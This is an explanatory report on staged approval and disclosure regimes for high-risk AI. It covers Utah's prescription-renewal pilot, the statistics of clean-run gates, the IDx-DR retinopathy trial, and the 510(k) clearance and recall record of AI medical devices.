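# Staged certification and disclosure regimes for high-risk AI systems

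## What staged approval is and when trust in it is warranted

Under an agreement with the state of Utah, the company Doctronic runs an AI system that renews prescriptions a doctor has already written. At first, a physician checks every renewal before it reaches a pharmacy. After 250 renewals within a group of medicines, the state may let the system send renewals in that group straight to the pharmacist if its record is good enough, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

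Staged approval is permission that widens step by step, with each step depending on evidence from the one before. The decision point between two steps is called a gate. Regulators use this method, or are considering it, for high-risk AI systems, which are those whose errors can seriously harm someone's health, safety, livelihood or rights. Examples include programs that diagnose disease, drive cars or screen job applicants.

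Staged approval is one of four instruments that regulators and developers combine. It limits how many people a hidden flaw can reach while evidence comes in. Testing, before and between the stages, measures how well the system performs in its intended use, meaning the task, users and conditions it is approved for. Operator training prepares the people who run, supervise or can override the system. They need it because people tend to accept an automated system's output without enough checking, which psychologists call automation bias. Disclosure provides information about a system, its tests or its failures, and its content can differ by recipient. Under the Utah office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), Doctronic must tell each patient that they are dealing with generative AI and how the company will use their data. The state receives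 a monthly report that includes the concordance rate, the share of cases in which the AI's decision and a human reviewer's agree.

Different parties can decide whether a system advances to the next stage. A regulator can decide itself, as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does for new drugs. It can also leave the judgement to an outside body, such as a testing firm, or to the developer, which checks its own system against the rules and declares that it complies. Real arrangements mix these approaches. In Utah, the company proposes safety benchmarks, clinicians from outside the government review the proposal, and both the AI office and the agency that licenses the profession must agree. Permission does not always amount to certification, a formal finding that a system meets set requirements. Under its agreement with Doctronic, Utah neither endorses nor approves the company's use of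 AI, so a patient who takes the state's permission as a finding of safety is mistaken.

### From drug trials to algorithms

The idea of staged approval comes mostly from medicine. Before a company may sell a new drug in the United States, it normally has to test the drug on animals, then on small groups of people, then in larger controlled trials, and bad results at any step can end the process. Andrew Tutt, then a lawyer at the US Department of Justice, recounted how Congress arrived at this system in *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017). The Food and Drug Act of 1906 set rules on purity and labelling, but companies could still sell almost any non-narcotic remedy to anyone. In 1937 a Tennessee manufacturer mixed an antibacterial drug, sulfanilamide, into diethylene glycol, a sweet-tasting chemical used as antifreeze, and sold the mixture without testing it on animals or people. More than a hundred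 people died, many of them children. The next year Congress gave the FDA power to review new drugs before sale.

That power had two gaps. The law did not specify what evidence a company had to provide, and doctors could give unapproved drugs to any number of patients if they called the work an experiment. When an American company applied in 1960 to sell the sedative thalidomide, it had already distributed tens of thousands of doses. The FDA delayed the application for a year, during which it emerged that the drug caused severe birth defects. Thousands of children worldwide were affected, including a handful in the United States whose disabilities resulted from the experimental doses. Congress then required controlled trials and safeguards for the people in them. The episode is relevant to AI pilots because requiring approval before sale protects few people if a company can reach the public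 by calling its release an experiment.

Civil aviation has a comparable system. A manufacturer must show a regulator, through analysis, ground tests and flight tests, that a new design is airworthy before airlines may carry passengers in it. Airline pilots must also qualify on the particular type of aircraft they fly. Ordinary software has had no comparable system. The Information Professionals Association's *AI Algorithms Need FDA-Style Drug Trials* argues that software companies typically test whether new code runs as expected and whether an update degrades the system, as if a drug company checked for contaminants but never studied the active ingredient.

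Tutt wanted a federal agency to approve certain complex and dangerous algorithms before sale, once the developer had shown that they were safe and effective for their intended use and that adequate measures would prevent harmful misuse. Most algorithms would need no such approval. He thought approval was warranted for the dangerous ones because buyers cannot judge an opaque product, courts are slow to compensate for harms that are hard to trace to anyone, and a failure in surgery or on a power grid can be grave. He preferred one agency to many because the same learning algorithm might one day drive a car and fly an aircraft, and two agencies might regulate it differently.

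Malgieri and Pasquale (2023), in *Licensing high-risk artificial intelligence*, shift the burden of proof further by proposing that a high-risk system be unlawful until its provider has shown that it is secure, non-discriminatory, accurate, appropriate and correctable. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT and Replika, a companion chatbot, after many people had started using them, and many users were distressed to lose them. Malgieri and Pasquale think the authority was right to act, but argue that a regulator who waits until people depend on a product will hurt somebody whether it bans the product or leaves it alone.

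Licences would also cover specific uses of a technology, not just the technology itself. Researchers have found that tiny tremors in mouse movements differ between people who search the web for Parkinson's disease and people who do not. A licence could let health care providers use these tremors for early diagnosis but forbid a firm from using them to identify people and discriminate against them.

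The White House was considering proposals of this kind in May 2026. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) described a possible executive order that would give the federal government a formal role in vetting new AI models before release, though some officials wanted early access without any power to block. Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, said that models should go through a process until proven safe, "just like an FDA drug", as quoted by the advocacy group Encode AI. The order issued at the start of June set up a voluntary evaluation instead. One obstacle was that the executive branch lacks clear authority to make vetting compulsory, as Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, discussed on a Lawfare podcast. Congress could grant that authority, and in the same week as the order, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan were circulating a bipartisan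 draft bill, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI a Markup*.

### What opponents say

The oldest complaints about staged approval are its cost and delay. Lyons (2026) argued in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* that compulsory vetting would probably do little for security while harming innovation and competition in a sector that now accounts for much of American growth. Tutt's answer to people who find regulation premature was that the technology may go from "too soon" to "too late" with almost no time in between. To people who dislike regulation altogether, he replied that some form of it will come anyway, so the choice is between piecemeal reaction and a planned system. This second reply is weaker, since a planned system can also be slow. A history of disasters is also a one-sided guide, because it includes people harmed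 when no approval was required but omits those who went without a useful product during a review.

As a practical measure, Malgieri and Pasquale proposed starting with the largest companies, such as those whose systems affect more than a million people, and extending the rules gradually. They conceded that size is a poor guide to danger, because a start-up that scores students can do serious harm. They therefore proposed lighter duties for small firms rather than outright exemptions. This leaves part of the cost objection unanswered. Staged approval addresses some of what remains, because people can use the product while evidence is still being gathered.

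An agency may also come to serve the companies it oversees, which political scientists call regulatory capture. The AI Now Institute's *Why an Independent Agency and Why the FDA* warns of both this and "check-box certification", in which companies satisfy the form of a review and regulators neglect the enforcement powers they already have. Tutt admitted that a single agency with broad authority risks capture, but thought the more likely alternative was incoherence and inaction. He would let other agencies keep overlapping powers, partly because two agencies are harder to capture than one. The proponents are less convincing on funding. Malgieri and Pasquale would fund the licensing body through fees from applicants, as drug companies help fund the FDA. The fees would pay for staff whom regulators badly need, but they would also make the agency's budget depend on the firms it judges.

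The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, worried that a government could use approval to punish companies it dislikes. It saw a special danger with AI because AI can generate speech. Malgieri and Pasquale had compared licensing with parade permits, which balance marchers' freedom of expression against safe and orderly streets. The comparison helps only where officials apply the rules evenly, and Cato doubted that they would.

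The objection most specific to AI is that software changes after approval, whereas a drug's molecule stays the same from trial to pharmacy. Malgieri and Pasquale cite a study by Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou in which ChatGPT became markedly worse at identifying prime numbers over time. They propose using the developer's original justification as a basis for periodic review. Utah limits the scope and length of permission instead. An agreement covers one named company and one described product for at most 12 months, with up to two extensions of a year each. Both approaches limit the damage, but someone still has to decide how large an update must be before the system goes back to an earlier stage.

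### Trusting the system and trusting its examiner

Besides keeping bad products off the market, approval lets people rely on systems they cannot examine themselves, and that reliance can be well or badly founded. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović, Miller and Goldberg, 2020) defines terms for this difference. On its account, trust always concerns a "contract", something a person expects the system to do in a particular context. A system is trustworthy to a contract if it is capable of keeping it. A person trusts the system if they believe it can keep the contract and accept the risk of being wrong. If the person perceives no risk, there is no trust.

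Trust in a system is warranted when the system's trustworthiness causes it. One can test this by making the system worse at its task, in reality or in a thought experiment, and seeing whether people's trust falls. If patients trust a diagnostic program because its screens look professional, their trust will not change when the program becomes less accurate but looks the same. Their trust is therefore unwarranted, even if the program is excellent and nobody is ever harmed. In practice, warranted trust is reliance justified by the system's actual performance in that use. Too much trust leads people to misuse a system, and too little leads them to leave a good one unused.

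Few patients or passengers can inspect a system's reasoning, so their trust must rest on outside evidence. Jacovi and Miller compare this to trusting a doctor who has a long record of correct diagnoses or graduated from a school with rigorous examinations. They call it extrinsic trust and describe it as essentially trust in the evaluation. It requires both a trustworthy system and a trustworthy evaluation, one that a system could pass only if it were capable of keeping the contract.

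Trusting the body that certifies a system means trusting its people to be competent, honest and independent of the developer, which is different from trusting the system itself. An honest and skilful regulator can pass a bad system because the trial was too small to expose the fault, and a captured regulator can pass a good one. Experts who vouch for a system also usually do not bear the risk themselves. A patient who reasons "the state allowed it, therefore it is safe" is assuming both that the officials are reliable and that their test could have caught a system like this one if it were dangerous.

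### How much a clean record can show

The second claim is partly a matter of arithmetic. If a system's true rate of serious errors is *p* and cases are independent, the chance that it handles *n* cases without a serious error is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When a system has such a clean run, statisticians conventionally rule out any value of *p* that would have made the run less than 5% likely. The largest value not ruled out satisfies (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, or equivalently *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05. Since ln 0.05 ≈ −3 and ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −*p* for small *p*, *np* ≈ 3 and *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

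Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons to remember this formula, which they credited to Hanley, whenever someone reports a complication rate of zero. They recommended it for samples of more than 30 patients. It gives a 95% upper limit of 3% after 100 clean cases, 1.2% after 250 and 0.3% after 1,000. The same reasoning, run the other way, gives the chance that a flawed system would get through a gate that demands a clean record:

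| Clean cases | 95% upper limit on the serious-error rate | Chance of a clean run if the true rate is 1 in 100 | Chance of a clean run if the true rate is 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 37% | 90% |
| 250 | 1.2% | 8% | 78% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | less than 0.01% | 37% |

A gate at 250 cases therefore catches most systems that make a serious error with one patient in a hundred, but lets through most that do so with one in a thousand. Whether that is acceptable depends on the harm and on how many cases the system will go on to handle. At an error rate of 0.3%, the upper limit after 1,000 cases without a serious error, a system that went on to handle 100,000 cases could cause 300 serious errors.

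The limit is an upper bound on the risk after a clean run, not an estimate of it. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues for combining the clean run with whatever else one knows, because it is "better to be candid than conservative". If a hundred similar products have all proved very safe, 3% after 100 cases is far too high an estimate. With a new kind of AI system, though, the developer and its critics usually disagree about that earlier knowledge, and a regulator may reasonably want a figure that does not depend on the developer's optimism. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that the 3/*n* rule can also lead decision makers into incoherent comparisons between interventions. If a clinic has had 10,000 clean cases and an AI system 250, their limits differ by a factor of 40 solely because of the sample sizes.

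Many gates use a concordance rate instead of, or as well as, a clean record. Here too a small sample leaves a wide range. If a doctor agrees with an AI system in 95 of 100 cases, the standard error is √(0.95 × 0.05 / 100), or about 2.2 percentage points. The textbook interval of two standard errors either way runs from about 91% to 99%, but it is unreliable this close to 100%. Wilson's interval, which works better in such cases, runs from roughly 89% to 98%. With 950 agreements in 1,000 cases, the range narrows to about 93.5% to 96%.

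This matters most for a pass mark. If a gate requires at least 95 agreements in 100, a system whose true rate is 90% would pass about 6% of the time, and a system whose true rate is 96%, which deserves to pass, would fail about 21% of the time. Agreement also doesn't guarantee correctness, because the doctor can err or drift into approving whatever appears on the screen. Nor does the rate show whether the five disagreements concerned a trivial matter of dosage timing or a dangerous drug interaction.

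### When the arithmetic stops applying

These figures are based on the assumptions that the cases are independent, the system stays the same, and later users resemble earlier ones. A staged rollout makes all three assumptions less likely to hold.

Cases are not independent when one fault affects many of them. Human doctors make different mistakes on different days, but every copy of an AI system has the same flaws, so a wrong entry in its drug data will produce the same wrong answer for every patient who takes that drug. Cases are also not independent when the same patients return. Two hundred and fifty renewals for 50 people provide less evidence than renewals for 250 people, and for some kinds of error they provide little more than one renewal per person would.

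The system may change between stages, since a company will want to fix the problems it finds in its first few hundred cases. The repaired version may well be better, but strictly it has a record of zero cases. Even if the software stays the same, what patients receive changes. During prior review, a doctor checks each decision before it takes effect, so patients receive the joint output of the AI and the doctor. In the next stage, the doctor moves to retrospective review, checking decisions after they have taken effect, and patients receive the output of the AI alone. The early record applies to this stage only if the reviewers wrote down every serious error they caught and corrected, because a record showing only that no patient came to harm is evidence about the AI and the doctor together.

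Early participants are often volunteers with simple cases, and wider release brings in older, sicker or more confused people. A pooled count can hide the same problem. If 250 clean renewals include only 30 for one group of medicines, the upper limit on the error rate is about 10% for that group, compared with 1.2% for the full 250. Utah originally let Doctronic advance after 250 renewals in total, but later required 250 in each medication group, which removes that weakness.

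The count of cases can mislead in two further ways. First, it may include cases that nobody checked, which do not belong in *n*. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) reported that Nolla Health, whose AI prescribes acne creams in Utah, will move to monthly spot checks of at least 10% of prescriptions after its first 500 patients. At that rate, 1,000 prescriptions without a known serious error may include only 100 checked ones, and the limit on the error rate is then 3% instead of 0.3%. Second, a developer may restart the count after a failure. A system with a true error rate of 1 in 100 has an 8% chance of a clean run of 250 cases, but a developer allowed ten attempts has a 57% chance of getting one. The 3/*n* rule therefore holds only if the regulator fixed the gate's sample size and number of attempts in advance.

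## An eye-screening AI that diagnoses without a doctor

IDx-DR is a program that looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage that diabetes does to the retina, in photographs taken at an ordinary doctor's office. Its maker, the Iowa company IDx, took advice from the FDA on the pass marks and statistical tests before the program's 2017 trial. In April 2018 the FDA authorised it, the first time the agency had let an AI system in any field of medicine make a diagnosis without a clinician interpreting the image. The company, now called Digital Diagnostics, sells the program as LumineticsCore.

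Retinopathy treatment works best when doctors find the disease early. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reported that more than 24,000 Americans lose vision to retinopathy each year, and that fewer than half of people with diabetes have their eyes examined as often as recommended. IDx-DR lets them have the examination at a clinic they already visit. A member of staff takes two photographs of each retina, and within seconds the software checks whether the images are good enough and prompts the operator to retake bad ones. Separate detectors then search for the signs an eye doctor would look for, such as tiny bulges in the blood vessels, bleeding and fatty deposits. A further algorithm combines their outputs into one of two results: the patient has "more than mild" retinopathy and needs to see a specialist, or the software has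 not detected it.

### A route for devices with no predecessor

US law sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. A device unlike anything on the market falls automatically into class III, the strictest. The De Novo route lets a company argue for a lower class. According to the FDA's *De Novo Classification Request*, the company must show that general controls, the duties common to all devices, give reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness, either alone or with special controls written for that type of device. The probable benefits must also outweigh the probable risks. If the FDA declines the request, the company may not sell the device. Until 2012, a company could use this route only after the FDA had found its product too different from existing devices. Congress then allowed direct requests. IDx filed one on 12 January 2018, and the FDA granted it 89 days later.

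A grant admits more than one product. It creates a regulation for the whole type, and later products can then reach the market by comparison with the first. The special controls for IDx-DR therefore bind its rivals too. The text in the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations, has six parts:

1. Software documentation must rest on an analysis of possible hazards, including cybersecurity and operator failures.
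2. Clinical data must show accuracy under the expected conditions of use, with confidence intervals, and must measure how much results vary with the user and the camera.
3. The company must provide a training programme on taking and processing good images.
4. The company must test how that training affects users' performance.
5. A protocol must describe how large a technical change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness.
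6. The labelling must summarise the trial and carry warnings, among them that the device gives a screening diagnosis only.

Two of these address problems that weaken Utah's early case counts. A company that uses several samples from one patient must justify treating them as independent. The change protocol specifies in advance which updates the company must submit to the regulator. Under IDx's protocol, a change above the stated level requires a new submission before the company may sell the altered version.

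### The trial

Ten primary care sites across the United States enrolled 900 people between January and July 2017. All were at least 22 years old and had diabetes, but had no symptoms or earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. Partway through, the study's statistician, who could not see any results, began a planned search for people with poorly controlled blood sugar so that the trial would include enough patients with retinopathy.

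IDx paid for the trial, so the trial needed safeguards against the company's influence. An outside firm locked the software before the trial began and kept IDx from accessing it until the data were final. The software sent its answers to a contract research organisation, and neither the clinics nor the people grading the disease saw them. This makes the comparison between the software and the graders cleaner than a concordance rate from prior review, where the doctor sees the AI's proposal before deciding.

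The reference standard came from the Wisconsin Fundus Photograph Reading Center, which has long graded retinal images for large diabetes trials. After the clinic's operator finished, a photographer certified by the center widened the patient's pupils and took stereoscopic images covering more than twice as much of the retina as the operator's, and a scan of the retina's thickness. Three expert readers graded the photographs by majority vote. "More than mild" meant level 35 or higher on a standard severity scale, or swelling at the center of the retina, in at least one eye.

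Of the 892 participants who completed everything, 40 had no finished grading from the center and 33 got no answer from the software. That left 819 for the main analysis:

| Measure | Raw count | Reported estimate (95% interval) | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity: share of patients with the disease whom the software flagged | 173 of 198 | 87.2% (81.8–91.2%) | 85% |
| Specificity: share of patients without it whom the software cleared | 556 of 621 | 90.7% (88.3–92.7%) | 82.5% |
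| Imageability: share of graded patients for whom the software gave an answer | 819 of 852 | 96.1% (94.6–97.3%) | – |

The reported specificity is a little above the raw 89.5% because the analysis corrected for the extra high-risk patients.

Both estimates beat their targets, but the interval for sensitivity extends well below 85%. The trial had to reject only lower values, a sensitivity under 75% and a specificity under 77.5%. With 198 patients who had the disease, a program with a true sensitivity of 80% would have had roughly a one-in-three chance of rejecting a sensitivity under 75%, but only about a 4% chance of also scoring above 85%. The trial established with confidence that sensitivity is in the eighties or a little higher. If all 40 ungraded patients had contradicted the software, sensitivity would have fallen to 80.7%.

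The 73 missing patients differed systematically from those analysed. Nearly half had clouded lenses or lenses that nobody could grade, compared with a tenth of the analysed patients. Black participants made up 47% of the missing and 28% of the analysed. Abràmoff and colleagues reported no significant difference by race, but in a direct comparison of those two shares, a gap this large would arise by chance only about once in a thousand times. They found no significant effect of race on accuracy among patients who got a result.

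An almost identical version of the software had reached a sensitivity of 97% on a laboratory set of images. The paper attributes the ten-point drop to a more demanding reference standard, less selected patients, and photographs taken by clinic staff. The drop is a good argument for requiring a trial in the setting where people will use the product. The paper also cites earlier studies in which ophthalmologists examining the eye directly caught 33%, 34% and 73% of cases by the same severity scale. Those studies had different patients, so the comparison is rough at best.

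### Four hours of training

Every operator had to attest that they had no experience photographing eyes. Each then had one four-hour session on taking images, improving bad ones and submitting them, with no further training during the study. According to the copy of the FDA's decision summary in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, trainees also certified that they had successfully imaged ten people before the trial began.

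The company's goal was for novices to obtain four good images from at least 80% of patients, and they comfortably exceeded it. About 65% of patients needed only one round of photographs, and 24% needed eye drops to widen the pupils. Every operator in the trial had the four-hour training, so the trial cannot separate the effect of the training from that of the software's instant feedback. The course did not cover spotting a wrong diagnosis, and the operators' task ended when the software accepted the images.

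### What the accuracy means for 1,000 patients

How many of a clinic's referrals are correct depends on the test's sensitivity and specificity and on prevalence, the share of patients who have the disease. Prevalence in the trial was about 24%, but the search for high-risk patients had raised it. Among the 500 analysed participants recruited without that search, 97 (19%) had the disease.

Take 1,000 patients with readable images and a prevalence of 20%, so that 200 have the disease and 800 do not. The software correctly refers 200 × 0.872 ≈ 174 and misses the other 26. It wrongly refers 800 × (1 − 0.907) ≈ 74. The same calculation at lower prevalence gives very different referrals:

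| Prevalence | Correctly referred | Wrongly referred | Missed | Chance that a referral is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 174 | 74 | 26 | 70% |
| 10% | 87 | 84 | 13 | 51% |
| 5% | 44 | 88 | 6 | 33% |

At a clinic with healthier patients, half or more of the people the same software refers would therefore turn out not to have the disease. The number of missed cases is also uncertain. At 20% prevalence, it could be anywhere from about 18 to 36, based on the trial's confidence interval for sensitivity. About 40 more patients would get no result. The FDA's warnings call for sending them to an eye specialist, which is sensible because 10 of the 33 such patients in the trial had the disease.

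Most of the missed patients would have moderate disease. The software flagged all 16 participants with the most advanced form, in which abnormal new vessels grow, and 37 of the 38 whose photographs showed sight-threatening disease. If participants whose swelling was visible only on the thickness scan are included, it flagged 47 of 51.

The FDA judged the remaining risk acceptable for two reasons. Retinopathy progresses slowly, so a later screening can catch what an earlier one missed, and patients should see an eye specialist every year anyway. The second reason is weak because the product is meant for people who don't go. The first holds only in part. In a separate study, 24 people each went through the whole procedure ten times, with three operators and two cameras, and 23 got the same result every time. This suggests that a patient whom the software misses today would probably get the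 same wrong result tomorrow, so repeat screening helps mainly once the disease has got worse.

### Who may use it, and who answers for a mistake

The authorisation covers adults with diagnosed diabetes and no previous diagnosis of retinopathy, and only images from one camera, the Topcon NW400. The system is labelled for use in primary care clinics, on patients with stable vision and no visual symptoms. People with blurred vision or floaters should not rely on it, and the trial excluded them.

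IDx-DR does not screen for glaucoma, which people with diabetes may be at higher risk of developing. Eleven participants in the trial had an enlarged hollow in the optic nerve, a possible sign of glaucoma, and the software referred only five of them. A patient told "nothing detected" may easily assume their eyes are healthy. In Jacovi and colleagues' terms, the patient then trusts the system to keep a contract that nobody tested.

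The special controls do not assign liability for a wrong diagnosis. The manufacturer accepted it by contract, an arrangement that *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* describes as innovative but exceptional. The arrangement suits an autonomous system, because a primary care doctor who was liable for the reading would want a specialist to check the image, which would defeat the system's purpose. The clinic is still responsible for choosing eligible patients, using the right camera, passing on the result and making the referral. Patients also cannot be compensated for a missed diagnosis until they discover it, which may take years because the disease progresses slowly.

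### Use after authorisation

The FDA put IDx-DR through one demanding review and then allowed it to be sold. None of the six special controls requires the company to measure accuracy again in routine use. The FDA's *Total Product Life Cycle* record for this type of device contains a single adverse event report, from 2025, involving glaucoma and raised pressure in the eye. The lack of other reports is weak evidence that the device rarely misses retinopathy, because a clinic that gets a false "not detected" result sees no error to report.

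The manufacturer reports that more than 1,000 clinics use the system, but the number of clinics does not measure how many patients they screen. The benefit also depends on whether referred patients see a specialist, which the software does not control. If only half of the 174 correctly referred patients in the example saw one, that would be 87 of the 200 with the disease.

*Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* describes ACCESS, a randomised trial in which Wolf and colleagues found that an autonomous AI system raised the share of young people with diabetes who completed screening to 100%. This is strong evidence that testing on the spot prevents missed appointments. However, it doesn't show that the system preserved anyone's sight, and many of the young people such a trial recruits are below IDx-DR's minimum age of 22.

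Accuracy trials are still the usual evidence. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, class sensitivity and specificity as surrogates for the outcomes patients care about. For retinopathy, these are better surrogates than most because early treatment is known to prevent visual loss, but an accurate diagnosis doesn't help referred patients who never get treated.

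The FDA later cleared competitors to IDx-DR, including EyeArt, from the Californian company Eyenuk, in August 2020 and AEYE-DS, from AEYE Health, in November 2022. EyeArt has the larger record outside company trials. In England's national screening programme, it caught 95.7% of the cases needing referral across 30,405 screening episodes. That figure cannot be assumed to hold for IDx-DR or for an American clinic with newly trained staff. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reports three pivotal studies of AEYE-DS in more than 1,200 patients, a larger pool than IDx's, though the investigators again included people from the company.

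Digital Diagnostics has tested LumineticsGo, a version for a cheaper handheld camera that could bring screening to poorer clinics. The camera takes one image per eye, with less contrast and a narrower view, so the software has less information to use. The 2017 figures came from a different camera and might not apply to this one, so the company ran a new study at eight primary care sites in 2023, described in *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system*.

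### Medicare's proposal to pay for the software

Clinics also need someone to pay for the test. In July 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the federal insurance programme for older Americans, proposed a category called Software as a Medical Service. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes it as the agency's first attempt to pay for such software separately rather than as part of another procedure. The proposal would move 21 billing codes, including retinal AI for diabetic retinopathy, into payment groups for new technology in 2027. CMS presented this as an interim measure while it worked out a broader policy, according to National Law Review's *CMS Releases CY 2027 Outpatient Prospective Payment System* (2026).

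The proposal applies to hospital outpatient departments. For doctors' offices, where IDx-DR was tested, CMS only asked for comments on how to pay for AI. CMS issued its final outpatient rule in early November 2026. National Law Review's *2027 OPPS Final Rule* (2026) lists key developments in surgery, imaging, drug prices and hospital-run clinics, so it is unclear from that list whether CMS adopted the software category as proposed.

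Paying per test rewards volume, because most of the cost of autonomous software comes before its first use and each extra reading costs almost nothing. Holland & Knight warn that spending could then rise without a clear link to patients' health. A clinic could earn the same fee for a patient who went on to treatment as for one who never saw a specialist.

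## AI medical devices cleared by comparison with older ones

Most AI devices reach American patients without a trial like IDx-DR's. The FDA's list of AI-enabled medical devices had 1,614 entries in September 2026. According to Mesko (2026), in *The Current State Of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, 1,553 of these (96%) came through 510(k), a shorter route named after a section of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Another 40 took the De Novo route, as IDx-DR did, and 21 went through premarket approval, the full review for the riskiest devices. About three quarters of the listed devices are for radiology.

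### How the comparison works

The company first chooses a device already legally on the market, which the FDA calls a predicate. The predicate may itself have reached the market by comparison with an older device. The company must then show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to the predicate. The new device must have the same intended use. If its technology differs, the difference must not raise new kinds of safety questions, and the company must supply data showing that the device is at least as safe and effective. The company files this evidence at least 90 days before it plans to start selling. Reviewers can put the file on hold and ask for more evidence. If they are satisfied, the FDA "clears" the device and usually posts a summary that the company wrote.

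The law does not generally require a prospective test, one that enrols patients and then follows what happens, because the new device only has to be as good as an existing one. A company with software that reads images can often show this by running it on stored scans whose diagnoses doctors already know. Such a test is cheap and can include many cases of a rare disease, but it reveals little about what happens when a clinic's scanner differs, when staff use the program on the wrong patients, or when a radiologist looks less carefully because the software found nothing. IDx-DR's sensitivity was ten percentage points lower in real clinics than on a laboratory set of images.

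Small losses can also add up along a chain of comparisons. Suppose the first device catches 90% of cases and reviewers accept any successor that is no more than two points worse than the device before it. After five generations, a device that catches only 80% could reach the market, even though each one stayed within the allowed margin. This risk is hypothetical, since reviewers can refuse a poor performer and later devices are often better. Abulibdeh and colleagues worry more about the evidence than the accuracy. Many of the older devices had little clinical validation, so a new device can inherit that gap in evidence.

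### What the public summaries leave out

George Siontis, a cardiologist at the University of Bern, and colleagues read the public documents for all 903 AI devices on the FDA's list up to August 2024 (*JAMA Network Open*, described by Hayes, 2025, in *Study*). The documents reported a clinical performance study for 505 devices (55.9%). For almost a quarter of the devices, the company said it had done no such study, and for almost a fifth, the documents didn't indicate whether there had been one. The most common study design was a retrospective analysis of existing data. Only 145 of the 505 studies gave any information by sex, and 117 by age.

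Most documents also omitted sensitivity and specificity, which a clinic needs to work out how many of a program's alerts will be correct for its own patients. According to IntuitionLabs, a software vendor, a review of 691 devices found that many FDA summaries did not describe the study's design. About one in six of the 1,016 devices on the list in December 2024 had no details about their AI in the public record.

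A company may have done testing that doesn't appear in a device's public summary. The FDA publishes what it calls "releasable information" and leaves out most of what companies submit, as Carey noted in *Radiology drives July FDA AI-enabled medical device update*. The agency also says that every listed device has had "a focused review" of its overall safety and effectiveness, according to AuntMinnie's *FDA updates its list of AI, machine learning-enabled medical devices*. That may be true, but a hospital choosing between two products has to rely on the agency's statement.

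Abulibdeh and colleagues looked for studies of whether the devices improved patients' health, and linked 34 of the 1,357 devices authorised by 5 December 2025 to a registered trial. Twelve had posted results, and three had a trial whose main outcome mattered directly to patients, such as death, serious illness or readmission to hospital. Companies sponsored 32 of the 34 trials, and 25 of the trials enrolled 500 people or fewer.

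The true number is probably higher than three, because the search for trials began with registration numbers in the FDA's summaries and would miss any trial that a summary did not cite. Many of the 1,357 devices are also products for which nobody would run a survival trial. In the FDA's July 2025 update, the most common type among 211 new entries was software that processes images automatically. But the shortage of trials is real for programs that influence a diagnosis. In radiology, the team found registered trials for 3 of 1,059 devices.

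### Recalls of devices with and without clinical studies

AI medical devices without reported validation were more likely to be recalled, as one would expect if thin evidence lets bad devices through. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 devices with the FDA's recall database in November 2024. Manufacturers had recalled 60 of them (6.3%), some more than once, for a total of 182 recalls. Of these recalls, 109 concerned wrong diagnoses or measurements, and 79 (43%) came within a year of clearance, about double the rate reported for 510(k) devices in general. After adjustment for type of manufacturer, year of clearance and medical specialty, the odds of a recall were 2.8 times higher for devices without reported validation (95% interval 1.6 to 4.7).

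The 43% is a share of recall events, not of devices. The same team estimated that 3.4% of devices had a recall within a year and 8.2% within five years.

*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) covers the same 903 devices that Siontis's group had studied. The researchers measured the time from authorisation to recall and added reports of problems from the FDA's adverse event database and from safety notices in 18 European countries. Manufacturers had recalled 43 devices (4.8%), half of them within 15 months of authorisation. The table gives the raw recall rates beside the model's estimate for an example radiology product that combines software with hardware and has no reported problems.

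| Clinical performance study in the public record | Devices | Recalled | Modelled one-year recall risk (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 505 | 13 (2.6%) | 3.7% (1.2–12.7%) |
| No | 218 | 17 (7.8%) | 4.9% (1.6–16.8%) |
| Not stated | 180 | 13 (7.2%) | 5.4% (1.6–19.2%) |

The two studies agree closely only when Ren and colleagues' raw counts are compared with Lee and colleagues' adjusted result. In the raw counts, the odds of recall without a clinical study were about 3.2 times the odds with one, while Lee and colleagues found a ratio of 2.8 after adjustment. Ren and colleagues' adjusted model put the risk without a study only about a third higher, and the intervals overlap almost completely. They treated a factor as raising the risk if the model gave at least an 80% probability that it did, which is a lenient test.

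Much of the difference probably comes from what each team adjusted for. Manufacturers recalled 12.1% of the products that combine software with hardware, against 2.1% of standalone programs. Ren and colleagues adjusted for this, but Lee and colleagues did not. If hardware makers are also less likely to report a clinical study, some of the 2.8 reflects faulty equipment rather than untested algorithms. However, Ren and colleagues also adjusted for problems reported after clearance. If poor testing causes problems that lead to recalls, that adjustment removes part of the effect being measured. Their method also deliberately pulls weak effects towards zero, which is sensible with 43 recalls and more than 30 candidate factors. Devices without a published study are recalled more often, but it is uncertain how many of those recalls a study would have prevented.

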